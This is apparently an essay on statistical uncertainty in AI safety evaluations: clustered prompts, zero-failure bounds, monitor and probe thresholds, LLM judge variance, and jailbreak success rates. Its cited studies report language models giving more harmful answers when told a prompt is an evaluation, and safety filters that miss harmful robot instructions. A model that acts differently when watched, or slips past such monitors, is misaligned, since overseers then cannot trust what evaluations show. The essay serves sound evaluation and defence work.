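Suppose a team can write 200 prompts to compare two filters and expects an ICC of 0.2 for the paired differences. Ten families of 20 prompts have a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, while 40 families of five have a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. The table uses the variance of the differences from the ten-family example, and its last column includes the t correction:

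| Families × prompts | Design effect | Equivalent independent prompts | Standard error (points) | Lead needed for significance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 20 | 4.8 | 42 | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| 20 × 10 | 2.8 | 71 | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| 40 × 5 | 1.8 | 111 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 200 × 1 | 1.0 | 200 | 2.1 | 4.1 |

A 6-point lead would be significant with 40 families but far from significant with ten. If each family had 20 prompts, the team would need 27 families (540 prompts) to match the precision of 40 families with five prompts each (200 prompts).

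Using 200 families of one prompt gives the smallest error, but a new family usually takes more work than another wording of an old one. If starting a family costs as much as writing r extra prompts, the most precise test for a given budget has about

m = √( r × (1 − ICC) / ICC )

prompts per family. For an ICC of 0.2, this is two prompts if r is 1 and about six if r is 10. Having at least two prompts in most families also lets the team estimate the ICC from its own results.

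Qiu's predictions are for single scores, and the ICC of single scores can differ from the ICC of paired differences. A team that used these predictions to plan a comparison could therefore choose the wrong number of families. The team can instead estimate the ICC of the differences from two filters that have already judged the same prompts, if the new candidates are likely to differ in similar ways.

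## Rare failures and settings chosen on one split in safety studies

Researchers need an estimate of how much results vary between scenario families to plan how many families a test should include. A test with no failures cannot provide that estimate, and safety tests often find none because the worst failures are rare. A few unusual items can also determine which alarm threshold or probe layer is chosen, so when a study makes that choice on one split, readers may not be able to tell how easily it could have been different.

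### No failures in 200 prompts

Suppose a filter handles all 200 prompts in a test correctly. If the prompts are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^200. The upper 95% limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For n independent observations it is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which gives 1.5% for 200 prompts. If the prompts come from ten families, and every prompt in a family fails or none does, the test has only ten observations and the limit is 26%.

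The 26% is a worst-case limit. A filter with an average failure rate above 26% would have less than a 5% chance of getting through ten randomly drawn families without a failure, however its failures are distributed among families. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 families, and lowering it to 1% takes 299, regardless of how many prompts each family contains.

For an intracluster correlation of 0.2, the limit is about 4% if the families' failure rates follow a smooth beta distribution, and about 7% if a quarter of the families produce all the failures. But the correlation can't be estimated from results that are all the same. The analyst has to take an estimate from a similar test with at least one failure, or report both 1.5% and 26% and explain what each assumes.

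A bootstrap can't measure the uncertainty in a failure rate when no failures were observed, because every resample of a column of zeros is another column of zeros. The interval runs from 0 to 0 whether the analyst draws prompts or families. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) reported such an interval in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They fine-tuned language models on several datasets, some of which make a model misbehave far beyond the subject of the training data, and used the models' activations to detect dangerous checkpoints. One of their baseline monitors raised no false alarms on 251 safe checkpoints, and a bootstrap of whole training runs gave an interval of 0.0 to 0.0%. The upper limit should be 1.2% if the checkpoints are independent and 8% if each of the 36 runs counts as one observation.

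Selection frequencies can mislead in the same way. Suppose filter A never fails and filter B fails on three prompts, all from one of the ten families. When families are resampled, A wins 65% of the time and ties with B in the rest. A program that gives ties to the first column would report that A wins 100% of the time if A is listed first. Yet the filters differ on only one family, and a test that reverses the signs of whole families' differences gives a p-value of 1.

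### How far a zero can be trusted

Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, tested whether safety monitors notice harmful instructions to robots. Each instruction names an ordinary kitchen task and gives a reason for it. The harm in the reason is implied, stated as a fact or announced outright, and a harmless version is included for comparison. The 51 harmful reasons are spread over five tasks.

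WildGuard, one of the text filters in the study, flagged none of the 51 instructions with implied harm. Karne and Balaji warn that the true rate could still be as high as 7%, the upper end of a two-sided interval. The one-sided limit is 5.7%. Both limits are calculated as if the reasons were independent. If each task acted as one observation, the one-sided limit would be 45%, so the test gives little evidence of how often WildGuard would flag such instructions for other tasks.

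A second split provides a more direct check. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that read a stream of attack prompts and raise an alarm when the prompts seem to come from an unknown source. An alarm is false if the stream comes from one known source. The monitor Persist-3 raised no false alarms on 1,835 such streams, which would put the upper limit on its false-alarm rate at 0.16% if the streams were independent.

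They then split the same pool of prompts differently and set the alarm threshold again by the same rule. The threshold barely changed, from 2.386 to 2.374, but this time there were ten false alarms in 2,425 streams, or 0.41%. If that were the true rate, the chance of no false alarms in 1,835 independent streams would be about 0.05%. The streams are not independent, however, because the same prompts can appear in many of them. The 0.16% limit does not account for this dependence or for each split having its own calibration data.

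The false alarm rate also depends on the length of the test. A follow-up set thresholds for a 0.5% limit on false alarms. SR-DKW, a monitor that accumulates evidence over a whole stream, raised no false alarms on streams of 40 prompts but raised one on 14.8% of streams of 1,000 prompts. Over the same increase in length, the rate for Persist-3, which uses only the last 12 prompts, rose from 0.05% to 1.0%.

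### Two p-values from twenty items

When there are a few failures instead of none, the bootstrap gives an interval, but different calculations can give different results. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* examined whether models behave differently when told that a prompt is part of a safety evaluation. The study used 20 items and, for the open model OLMo-3, compared the base version with the instruct version, which was further trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

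Compared with neutral wording, the evaluation wording raised the base model's share of harmful answers from 19.6% to 26.1% and lowered the instruct model's from 6.4% to 3.6%. In a logistic regression, the coefficient for this difference between the models was −0.99, with a clustered standard error of 0.44 and a p-value of 0.025 from the usual large-sample formula. The researchers then resampled the 20 items 1,000 times, refitting the regression each time. The coefficient stayed negative in 99.5% of resamples, but the p-value from the studentized bootstrap was 0.18.

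These results are compatible because they measure different things. The 99.5% figure depends only on the coefficient's sign. The studentized bootstrap divides the coefficient's change in each resample by that resample's standard error, and counts how often the result, t*, is at least as far from zero as the original ratio of −2.25. A resample with a coefficient of −2.0 and a standard error of 0.44 gives a t* of −2.3, and one with a coefficient of −0.4 and a standard error of 0.25 gives about 2.4. Both resamples keep the negative sign but count towards the larger p-value.

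The instruct model gave only 48 harmful answers in 840 attempts, and 29 of those were responses to one item. About 36% of resamples leave that item out, so the coefficient and its standard error can change a lot from one resample to the next. The regression could not be fitted in 26 resamples, and the researchers dropped them. Refusals were much more common, and for them the two methods nearly agreed, with p-values of 0.050 and 0.062.

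The researchers attribute the p-value of 0.18 to a known weakness of the bootstrap for rare events and treat 0.025 as the main result. The bootstrap does have this weakness, but 0.025 isn't reliable either, because it depends on a standard error estimated from a few items with harmful answers. The data support the direction of the effect in these 20 items better than they support either p-value.

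Another comparison in the same study shows how much a single item can affect the result. The instruct model gave 10 harmful answers under the evaluation wording and 20 when the prompt claimed to come from a live user. A Wilcoxon test, which ranks the items by their differences, gave a p-value of 0.024, while the clustered regression gave 0.175. Six items had fewer harmful answers under the evaluation wording and the other 14 were tied. The Wilcoxon p-value is low because all six differences point the same way, whereas the regression gives far more influence to the item with 29 harmful answers. An exact test on the direction of the six differences gives 0.031, which is probably the fairest summary of the direction.

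The study also singles out the OLMo-3 instruct model as the only one of five instruct models that refused more often under the evaluation wording than under the live-user wording. To test whether the same model would stand out with other items, the researchers could resample the 20 items with all five models' answers and count how often OLMo-3 alone shows this pattern. They resampled items to compare the base and instruct versions, but they don't report this count. OLMo-3's difference was 4.3 points, about 1.3 standard errors in the regression, so it would stay positive in roughly 90% of resamples. OLMo-3 could not be the only model with a positive difference much more often than that.

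### Probe layers that change between folds

Karne and Balaji also trained probes on the activations of two robot models and of the language and vision models from which these were built. They held out one task at a time and chose the layer using the other tasks. These are the choices for four of the models:

| Model | Layers searched | Layer chosen in each fold |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (language) | 8 to 32 | 14, 14, 14, 14, 14 |
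| OpenVLA-OFT (robot, built from Llama-2) | 8 to 32 | 22, 15, 11, 24, 21 |
| PaliGemma (vision and language) | 4 to 18 | 14, 13, 13, 12, 14 |
| π0.5 (robot, built from PaliGemma) | 4 to 18 | 6, 4, 6, 14, 4 |

The choice was much less stable for the robot models. As in nested cross-validation, the folds share most of their data, so choices based on entirely new tasks would probably vary more. For π0.5, two of the five choices were the lowest layer the search allowed. Without that restriction, the search picked the input end of both robot models, where the probes did about as well as a classifier that only counts words. Karne and Balaji therefore excluded the first quarter of the layers, a rule they fixed before seeing any results from the restricted search. The rule is sensible, but it also helped determine which layer was chosen.

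An analyst could estimate how often the search would select the layer with new reasons on the same kitchen tasks by resampling the reasons within each task, keeping the versions of each reason together, and repeating the search on each resample. Claims about new tasks would require resampling the tasks, and five tasks are too few for that. The study reports the choices for the five folds but does not repeat the search on resamples.

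### Thresholds set by one harmless item

The alarm thresholds for the probes were even less reliable. Karne and Balaji aimed for a 1% false-alarm rate, but each fold had only 40 to 47 harmless instructions for setting the threshold. One per cent of 47 is less than one instruction, so they had to set the threshold just above the highest score of any harmless instruction.

For n independent harmless items, a threshold set this way has an expected false-alarm rate of 1/(n + 1) on new items, or just over 2% with the 45 items here. The chance that the true rate exceeds x is (1 − x)^n, so there is a 64% chance that it exceeds the intended 1%. To be 95% sure of staying below 1%, the researchers would need 299 harmless items. The threshold is even less reliable when items are clustered. For another of the vision and language models, the threshold set on four tasks in one fold flagged six of the ten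 harmless instructions for the fifth task.

A probe with a high AUROC can also miss most harmful instructions if its threshold is poor. The π0.5 probe had an AUROC of about 0.97 for instructions that announced the harm outright, but it flagged only 16% of them. The published interval for that rate, 6 to 25%, comes from resampling the reasons. Karne and Balaji describe the probes' flag rates as indicative only, because the thresholds are so noisy.

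For the text filters, they did include the threshold in the resampling. They first set each filter's threshold on 10,000 harmless chat prompts, where a 1% limit on false alarms allows 100. They then set it again on 71 harmless robot instructions, allowing one false alarm. Their main measure is the share of harmful runs in which the robot completed the task and the filter raised no flag. For Qwen3Guard, when the harm was stated as a fact, this share was 94% with the chat threshold (interval 86 to 99%). With the robot threshold it was 85%, and resampling both the reasons and the 71 harmless instructions gave an interval of 5 to 98%.

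The reason for such a wide interval is easy to see when the threshold moves by one harmless item:

| False alarms allowed in 71 | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 46% | 85% |
| 2 | 14% | 31% | 19% |
| 4 | 11% | 23% | 11% |
| 7 | 11% | 6% | 0% |

When the harm is stated as a fact, allowing a second false alarm cuts the share of runs Qwen3Guard misses from 85% to 19%. Under the same condition, Llama Guard 3 misses the fewest runs of any filter when one false alarm is allowed and the most when seven are.

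A team choosing a filter from this table would want to know how often each one misses the fewest runs when both sets of instructions change. Karne and Balaji report an interval for each filter but no selection frequencies or paired gaps. An analyst could compute these frequencies from the resamples behind the published intervals by setting all the filters' thresholds on the same draw of harmless instructions in each resample and recording which filter missed the fewest runs.

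### A threshold that also defines danger

Nghiem and colleagues ask each checkpoint 72 questions and calculate the share of usable answers that are misaligned. They classify a checkpoint as dangerous if this share exceeds the threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm if the share it predicts from activations exceeds the same threshold.

They compared 13 thresholds on 624 checkpoints from 48 training runs, using a score that combines the accuracy of the alarms with the share of dangerous checkpoints caught and gives more weight to the accuracy of the alarms. A threshold of 5% had the highest score, but they chose 6% because it was almost level and missed fewer dangerous checkpoints. The counts below follow from their published rates:

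| Threshold | Dangerous checkpoints | Missed | False alarms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 188 | 30 | 6 | 93.6% |
| 6% | 167 | 14 | 10 | 93.4% |

With one fewer false alarm, the 6% threshold would have scored 93.9% and ranked first. The two scores also measure performance on different tasks, because raising the threshold reclassifies 21 checkpoints as safe. When all 72 answers are usable, four misaligned answers are 5.6% and five are 6.9%, so choosing between the thresholds means deciding whether four misaligned answers count as dangerous, which resampling can't determine. It would be clearer to define danger first and then choose the alarm threshold separately.

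The split was also easy for the monitor. Each model was fine-tuned on each dataset three times with different random seeds, and the researchers chose the threshold by holding out one seed at a time. Every held-out run therefore had the same model and dataset as two of the runs used to choose the threshold. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on dangerous and safe checkpoints, was 94.7% with seeds held out but only 71.7% with whole datasets held out.

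On three entirely new datasets, the monitor did much better than the second figure suggests, missing four of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%). The interval for this miss rate, computed by resampling runs, is 0.4 to 3.6%. But three of the four misses involve the same model and dataset, one for each seed. If the eight combinations of model and dataset that became dangerous were resampled instead, about a tenth of resamples would contain no misses, so the interval would start at zero, and its upper end would be about 5%.

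Changing the prompts that define the monitor's measurements affected the threshold more than the ranking of checkpoints. When another language model paraphrased these prompts, the AUROC fell only from 0.989 to 0.984, but the miss rate at the 6% threshold rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. Choosing a new threshold of 5.1% lowered the miss rate to 4.6%.

To test whether the choice between 5% and 6% is stable, the researchers would have to resample combinations of model and dataset, refit the monitor and compare the thresholds again each time. For claims about new data, they would have to resample whole datasets instead. The published choice comes from a single comparison, and four calibration datasets are too few to estimate reliably how often each threshold would be chosen.

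Nghiem and colleagues handled another near tie more carefully. They compared 12 combinations of inputs and classifiers for an alarm meant for longer training runs. The combination with the highest balanced accuracy, 82.3%, used only the size of the main shift in activations. The second, at 81.4%, also used the number of training steps. A bootstrap interval for the difference included zero, so they applied a tie rule they had declared in advance and chose the option with the higher AUROC, which was the second (0.813 versus 0.811).

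A margin of 0.002 is too small to show that either option is better, but options that nearly tie on one dataset can perform very differently on another. On longer runs with a harmless dataset, an alarm based only on the activation shift wrongly flagged about 69% of checkpoints. The alarm that also used the number of steps kept false alarms low for most models, although its calibration data included extra harmless long runs.

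### Two monitors and ten attack sources

Qian and colleagues also measured how much their two monitors add to an existing filter. They replayed stored results for ten attack sources, each held out in turn with five random seeds, and counted the share of originally successful attacks that the combined system would have blocked. The intervals are for each monitor's gain over the filter alone:

| Existing filter | Blocked by the filter alone | Gain from Persist-3 (points) | Gain from SR-DKW (points) |
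|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 7.4 (3.3 to 11.8) | 10.0 (4.1 to 16.1) |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 7.0 (2.6 to 12.6) | 9.6 (2.8 to 18.8) |

All four intervals exclude zero, so each monitor adds something. Qian and colleagues also state that SR-DKW blocks more attacks than Persist-3, by 2.6 points with either filter, but the table has no interval for that gap. Overlap between the two monitors' intervals doesn't show whether the gap is real, because both monitors read the same streams.

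As a rough check, the published intervals imply standard errors of about 2.2 and 3.1 points with MTK. The gap would be significant only if the correlation between the two gains were above about 0.93, even before correcting for having just ten sources. With Prompt Guard 2, the standard errors are about 2.6 and 4.1 points. The standard error of a difference can't be smaller than the difference between the two standard errors, which is 1.5 points here, so the gap is at most about 1.7 standard errors.

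The monitors' thresholds were also not equally strict. With MTK, SR-DKW sent an extra 10.9% of prompts for review and Persist-3 an extra 8.0%. If Persist-3's gain grew in proportion to the prompts it sent for review, it would reach 10.1 points at SR-DKW's level. Gains usually grow more slowly than that, but much of the 2.6-point gap could still come from the difference in thresholds.

In a larger comparison with eleven held-out sources, the thresholds followed the same limits on false alarms. SR-DKW detected 64.8% of streams that switched to an unknown source, and Persist-3 detected 45.8%. By the same rough method, corrected for the small number of sources, this gap would be significant if the two detection rates had a correlation of at least about 0.4 across sources. A correlation that high is plausible because some sources are probably hard for both monitors.

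To test the choice of monitor, an analyst would resample whole attack sources, keep both monitors' results for each source together, reset both thresholds to the same false-alarm limit, and record which monitor blocks more attacks. Resampling the 1,729 successful attacks individually would be wrong, because the same prompt can appear in many streams. Qian and colleagues resampled sources for their intervals and recalibrated Persist-3 on a second split, but they don't report how often each monitor blocks more attacks across resamples.

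## Variation that resampling test items does not show

Resampling attack sources or scenario families shows how the selected option depends on the material in the test. Researchers also decide how to word the prompts, how the models generate answers and which scorer to use. Those decisions stay the same in every resample, so one filter can score higher than another in all 10,000 resamples and still score lower under a different reasonable setup.

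### Three models under 48 configurations

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, compared three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, on five alignment benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests truthfulness, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social bias, ToxiGen covers implicit hate speech, and XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests. They varied four settings:

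- the prompt template (minimal, with a role, detailed, or asking for step-by-step reasoning)
- the decoding (always the likeliest token, or sampling at a temperature of 0.3 or 0.7)
- the number of worked examples in the prompt (none, three or five)
- the scoring (reading the label from the model's written answer, or taking whichever listed answer the model considers most probable)

Probability scoring involves no sampling, so it is paired with only one decoding method. That leaves 48 configurations for each benchmark except CrowS-Pairs, which has 12 because it allows only probability scoring. With three models, the grid has 612 valid cells.

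For each pair of models, Li and colleagues count the configurations in which each model leads. The flip rate is the smaller count divided by the total number of configurations. If model A leads in six of ten configurations, model B leads in three, and they tie in one, the flip rate is 3/10, or 30%. The rate is zero when at least one of the models never leads, and it can't exceed 50%.

The table gives the highest flip rate for any pair and the number of different orderings of the three models. The last two columns leave out the step-by-step template and the temperature of 0.7, which are less standard on these benchmarks.

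| Benchmark | Highest flip rate | Orderings (of 6) | Highest flip rate, narrower grid | Orderings, narrower grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47.9% | 5 | 40.7% | 4 |
| BBQ | 43.8% | 4 | 40.7% | 3 |
| ToxiGen | 35.4% | 5 | 44.4% | 4 |
| XSTest | 29.2% | 6 | 33.3% | 5 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 25.0% | 3 | 0% | 2 |

On the full grid, at least one pair of models switches order on every benchmark, and on XSTest an evaluator could produce any of the six possible orderings of the three models. On the narrower grid, no pair switches order on CrowS-Pairs, where the two remaining orderings differ only by a tie. Five of the six orderings remain on XSTest.

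Some of these reversals occur because probability scoring and scoring of written answers measure different things. On TruthfulQA, the models kept the same order in all 12 configurations with probability scoring. The highest flip rate was 36.1% with written answers and 47.9% when Li and colleagues mixed the two kinds of scoring. On XSTest and ToxiGen, however, written answers alone gave a flip rate of 36.1%, so mixing doesn't explain the reversals there.

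The flip rate also counts a lead of one item the same as a lead of 20 points, so two nearly equal models can easily have a rate close to 50%. But some of the reversals were large. In a separate check, Li and colleagues took three random subsamples of TruthfulQA, each with 80% of the items, and ranked the models under four configurations:

| Template and scoring | Order in all three subsamples |
|---|---|
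| Minimal, written answers | Yi, Mistral, Qwen |
| Minimal, probabilities | Mistral, Qwen, Yi |
| Detailed, written answers | Qwen, Yi, Mistral (Qwen and Yi tied once) |
| Detailed, probabilities | Mistral, Qwen, Yi |

In the first configuration, neighbouring models were at least 15 points apart in every subsample. An analyst who resampled items under any one of these configurations would probably have called the ranking fairly stable, yet each of the three models comes first in at least one configuration. The check on items is weak because a score on 80% of the items varies only half as much around the full score as a score on a fresh sample would.

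Li and colleagues limit their claims to this grid. They used one fixed sample of 292 to 295 items per benchmark, and they ran the models in a compressed 4-bit format that fits on consumer hardware. When they repeated a small part of the grid at higher precision, the order of the three models stayed the same in 17 of 18 comparisons, although one score moved by 20.7 points. They chose the configurations by hand, so a flip rate of 48% doesn't mean that 48% of evaluators would get the opposite result.

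The results may not carry over to larger models either. Li and colleagues ran four configurations on larger versions of two of the models. On XSTest, the gap between the highest and lowest score shrank from 34.6 to 6.8 points for Qwen and from 13.9 to 2.0 for Yi. On TruthfulQA, the gap grew from 49.4 to 63.1 points for Qwen and from 21.7 to 27.5 for Yi.

Stating the settings doesn't fully solve the problem. Li and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-7B on TruthfulQA through three popular evaluation packages with nominally identical settings, and it scored 46.0%, 61.7% and 67.7%. The packages score different sets of candidate answers, and they may also have drawn different questions. An audit of the researchers' own code found eight errors, and fixing them changed individual scores by up to 51 points.

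### When another model does the scoring

Many safety tests use a language model as the judge, which adds another choice. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how this choice affects results on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The items were 141 responses that four models gave to 36 prompts. Three judge models rated every response as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the judge's instructions and repeating each rating eight times.

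Messing then divided the variance of the average safety score among its sources:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Which judge | 43.8% |
| Which items, within a type of hazard | 20.8% |
| Item-by-judge interaction | 16.7% |
| Wording-by-judge interaction | 12.4% |
| Wording alone | Under 0.5% |

Judges account for the largest share because some are stricter than others about everything. The item-by-judge interaction measures how much they disagree about particular responses. For example, in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), Claude Haiku rated most responses in one category unsafe, on the grounds that a model should not give advice in regulated fields. The judges agreed more closely about violence.

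In a simplified version of Messing's formula, with N items and M judges, the variance of the average is

σ²_judge / M + σ²_item / N + σ²_item×judge / (N × M)

The first term doesn't contain N, so adding items can't reduce it. Messing demonstrated this on Chatbot Arena data by estimating the average result over 15 combinations of judge and wording. With 2,000 comparisons, an ordinary 95% interval from a single combination contained that average only 78% of the time. Coverage was better with 100 comparisons, because the extra data narrowed the interval around the result for that one combination.

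The 43.8% is less of a concern for someone choosing between models, though. A judge's strictness cancels in the paired difference if it applies equally to every model, so the order changes only if judges favour different models. Messing's analysis treats the response as the thing being measured and, as Messing acknowledges, doesn't estimate this interaction between tested model and judge. The figures therefore show how far a reported safety rate could move, but not how often the choice would change. Messing discloses contract work for MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate and funded the research.

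Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, did estimate that interaction, using 350,000 judgments of up to 59 systems by nine judges on general assistance tasks. If σ²_s is the variance between systems and σ²_sj is the variance of the system-by-judge interaction, the reliability of a ranking from one judge can't rise above

σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sj)

however many items the test has. With all nine judges in the analysis, this limit was 0.60 for MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks. It rose to 0.80 when Anand kept only the six current-generation judges, so it depends heavily on which judges a researcher is willing to consider.

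The interaction also depends on the judge's task. When judges picked the better of two responses instead of scoring each from 0 to 5, the limit rose to 0.99, though that result comes from only 11 systems. The comparison format also introduces order bias, since a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its response first. A team can remove most of that bias by running every comparison in both orders.

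Two judges can report almost the same total while disagreeing about individual responses. In a check of 250 responses for *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, one judge rated 21 responses unsafe and another rated 19. Both rated 14 responses unsafe, but they disagreed on 12 others, for an agreement rate of 95.2%. Some disagreement of this kind arises because a single judge's ratings vary between runs. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that rerunning one unchanged judge on the same responses moved the total by about a point but changed the outcome for 21.2% of prompts. Researchers measuring the effect of changing judges should therefore compare it with the effect of running the same judge twice.

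### Why two studies disagree about prompts

Prompt templates helped to reverse rankings in the study by Li and colleagues, while wording alone contributed less than 0.5% of the variance in Messing's study. Li and colleagues changed the question put to the tested models, which changed the models' answers. In the AILuminate analysis, Messing kept the answers fixed and changed only the instructions to the judge.

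The studies also allowed different kinds of prompt changes. Messing accepts only wordings that keep the same task, answer format, type of reasoning and scoring, whereas Li and colleagues included a template with an instruction to reason step by step. Such a rule can have a very large effect. In a separate analysis of MMLU, Messing did reword the questions given to the tested models, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four wordings. A fifth wording, which Messing excluded, had no instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance related to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

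Finally, the studies estimate different quantities. A flip rate is above zero if the usual loser wins in even one configuration. Messing's percentages are shares of the variance of an average, so a source can have a small share because another source is large. Averaging over several wordings further reduces the share due to wording.

The published shares appear to describe a test that uses all five wordings, because they closely reproduce the savings that Messing projects for smaller tests. With a single wording, the wording-by-judge interaction would be five times as large, or 62 on the same scale, compared with 43.8 for the choice of judge. Rewording the instructions moved the three judges in different directions. These shifts nearly cancelled when averaged across judges, but they would not cancel for a team that uses one judge.

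This helps explain a result that seems to contradict Messing's. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), researchers gave 12 sets of instructions to one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the measured rate of harmful responses changed by up to 24.2 points. The gap between the highest and lowest of 12 results will look larger than a share of variance. The ratings of Messing's items also had less room to vary, since the judges rated 94% of the items safe. Together, the two studies suggest that a team with one judge should test several wordings of its instructions, even though wording has little effect on an average over several judges.

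### Attack success rates

The choice of judge can matter even more when researchers measure how often attacks get past a model's safeguards. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attack methods on three models, using 50 harmful requests and three ways of deciding whether an attack had succeeded. The first was keyword matching, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second was a trained classifier, and the third was a language model that rated whether the response was specific and convincing.

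One method ranked first of the eight under keyword matching, with a success rate of 96.0%, and last under the language-model judge, with 2.7%. A review of 50 of its responses found that 31 only restated the request in English. Keyword matching counts such a response as a successful attack because it contains no refusal. The 93-point gap is far too large to come from the choice of test requests.

Nguyen and colleagues also reversed a ranking by changing how many responses each method could generate. On one model, the first method led 64% to 32% when it could generate up to 25 responses per request and the second only one. When both could generate up to five, the first trailed 16% to 66%. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the first method could run, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal. The researchers didn't repeat the full experiment and don't claim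 statistical significance.

Someone choosing the safest model would have been on firmer ground. Averaging the published success rates over the eight methods gives the same order under all three scoring procedures:

| Model | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 44.8% | 14.8% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.5% | 17.8% | 23.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | 86.8% | 27.5% | 47.3% |

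Individual methods don't always follow that order. For one of the eight methods, Llama 2 had the highest success rate of the three models, 60%, under the classifier, but the lowest under the other two procedures. A team that tested only that method and used the classifier could have rejected the model that was safest on average.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that researchers should report results for every configuration of an attack that they tried. They ask for the best success rate, the mean, and the union, which is the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeded. They measured all three for two attack families on 100 requests, with nine configurations of the first family and 36 of the second:

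| Attack family and model | Best | Mean | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| First, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| Second, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Second, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Second, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

Maple and colleagues argue that a defender who looks only at the best configuration will underestimate how many requests are at risk, because different configurations succeed on different requests. They accept that the best rate is meaningful, since an attacker will use whatever works, but not that it is the only rate that matters. They add that reporting the other rates takes little extra work, since researchers have usually run several configurations already.

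The union is a useful warning, but it mixes the effect of changing the configuration with the effect of trying more times. An attack tried in 36 configurations gets 36 chances, which would raise its success rate even if the configurations were identical. If each attempt independently succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect without any attack. Llama 2 gave no successful response when they sent each request once, but after 100 tries, half of the requests had at least one response that the language-model judge scored as successful. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare the union with the same number of repeated attempts at one configuration.

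Maple and colleagues calculate a sensitivity measure, (best − mean) / best, which depends on which configurations they include in the mean. The measure is 0.80 for the second attack family on Mistral, where six of the 36 configurations had success rates between 49% and 81% and none of the others exceeded 28%. Using only those six would lower the measure to 0.19.

Which model looked safer depended more on the attack family than on the summary. In all three columns, Mistral looks safer than Qwen against the first attack family and less safe against the second. A comparison that used only one family would have favored the same model in every column, and switching to the other family would have reversed the result.

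### When to resample judges and settings

As with items, whether to resample settings or judges depends on the claim. If a company will always run a filter with the same settings, the analyst should keep those settings fixed and resample only items or families. Judges should also stay fixed when a study reports the average verdict of a particular panel and makes no claim about other judges. Messing notes that an interval that allows for new judges is too wide for this purpose, and covers the panel's own average 99 to 100% of the time instead of 95%.

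Resampling judges makes sense when the claim extends to other judges and the study's judges are a reasonable sample of them. The analyst can then use the crossed bootstrap. When researchers have deliberately picked a few judges or settings, listing the result for each is usually clearer.

Suppose filter A leads filter B by 6 points according to one judge and by 4 points according to another, but trails by 4 points according to a third. Resampling the three judges gives 27 possible draws, and A wins in 20 of them, or 74%. Adding a fourth judge that always agrees with the third would reduce this to 59%, even though the filters and the test are the same. Listing the three gaps would be more informative than reporting either percentage, because readers could see that the choice depends on whether the third judge is right.

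A percentile interval from resampling hand-picked settings has the same weakness. It estimates how much the result would vary if someone drew new settings by the same process, but the original settings were not drawn at random. On ToxiGen, Li and colleagues found that their settings explained 14.9 times as much variance as the choice of model, with a bootstrap range from 3.2 to 249. They describe such ranges as the result of resampling within their own grid and make no claim about other configurations.

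Other researchers make the wider assumption. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three families of prompts as a sample of the strategies in common use, and Messing treats prompt wordings as random draws. Treating prompts as a sample is easier to defend for interchangeable rewordings than for three deliberately different strategies. With judges, even the population is hard to define. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) counts a judge as new after any change to the model, chat template, scoring instructions, decoding, answer parser or serving software.

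A team could justify a population interval by listing the eligible judges and wordings and sampling from that list at random. It would still need to allow for judges that make similar errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Dividing nine by the design effect, 1 + 8 × 0.39, gives the equivalent of about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 items, so any resample of those judges would also be wrong on those items.
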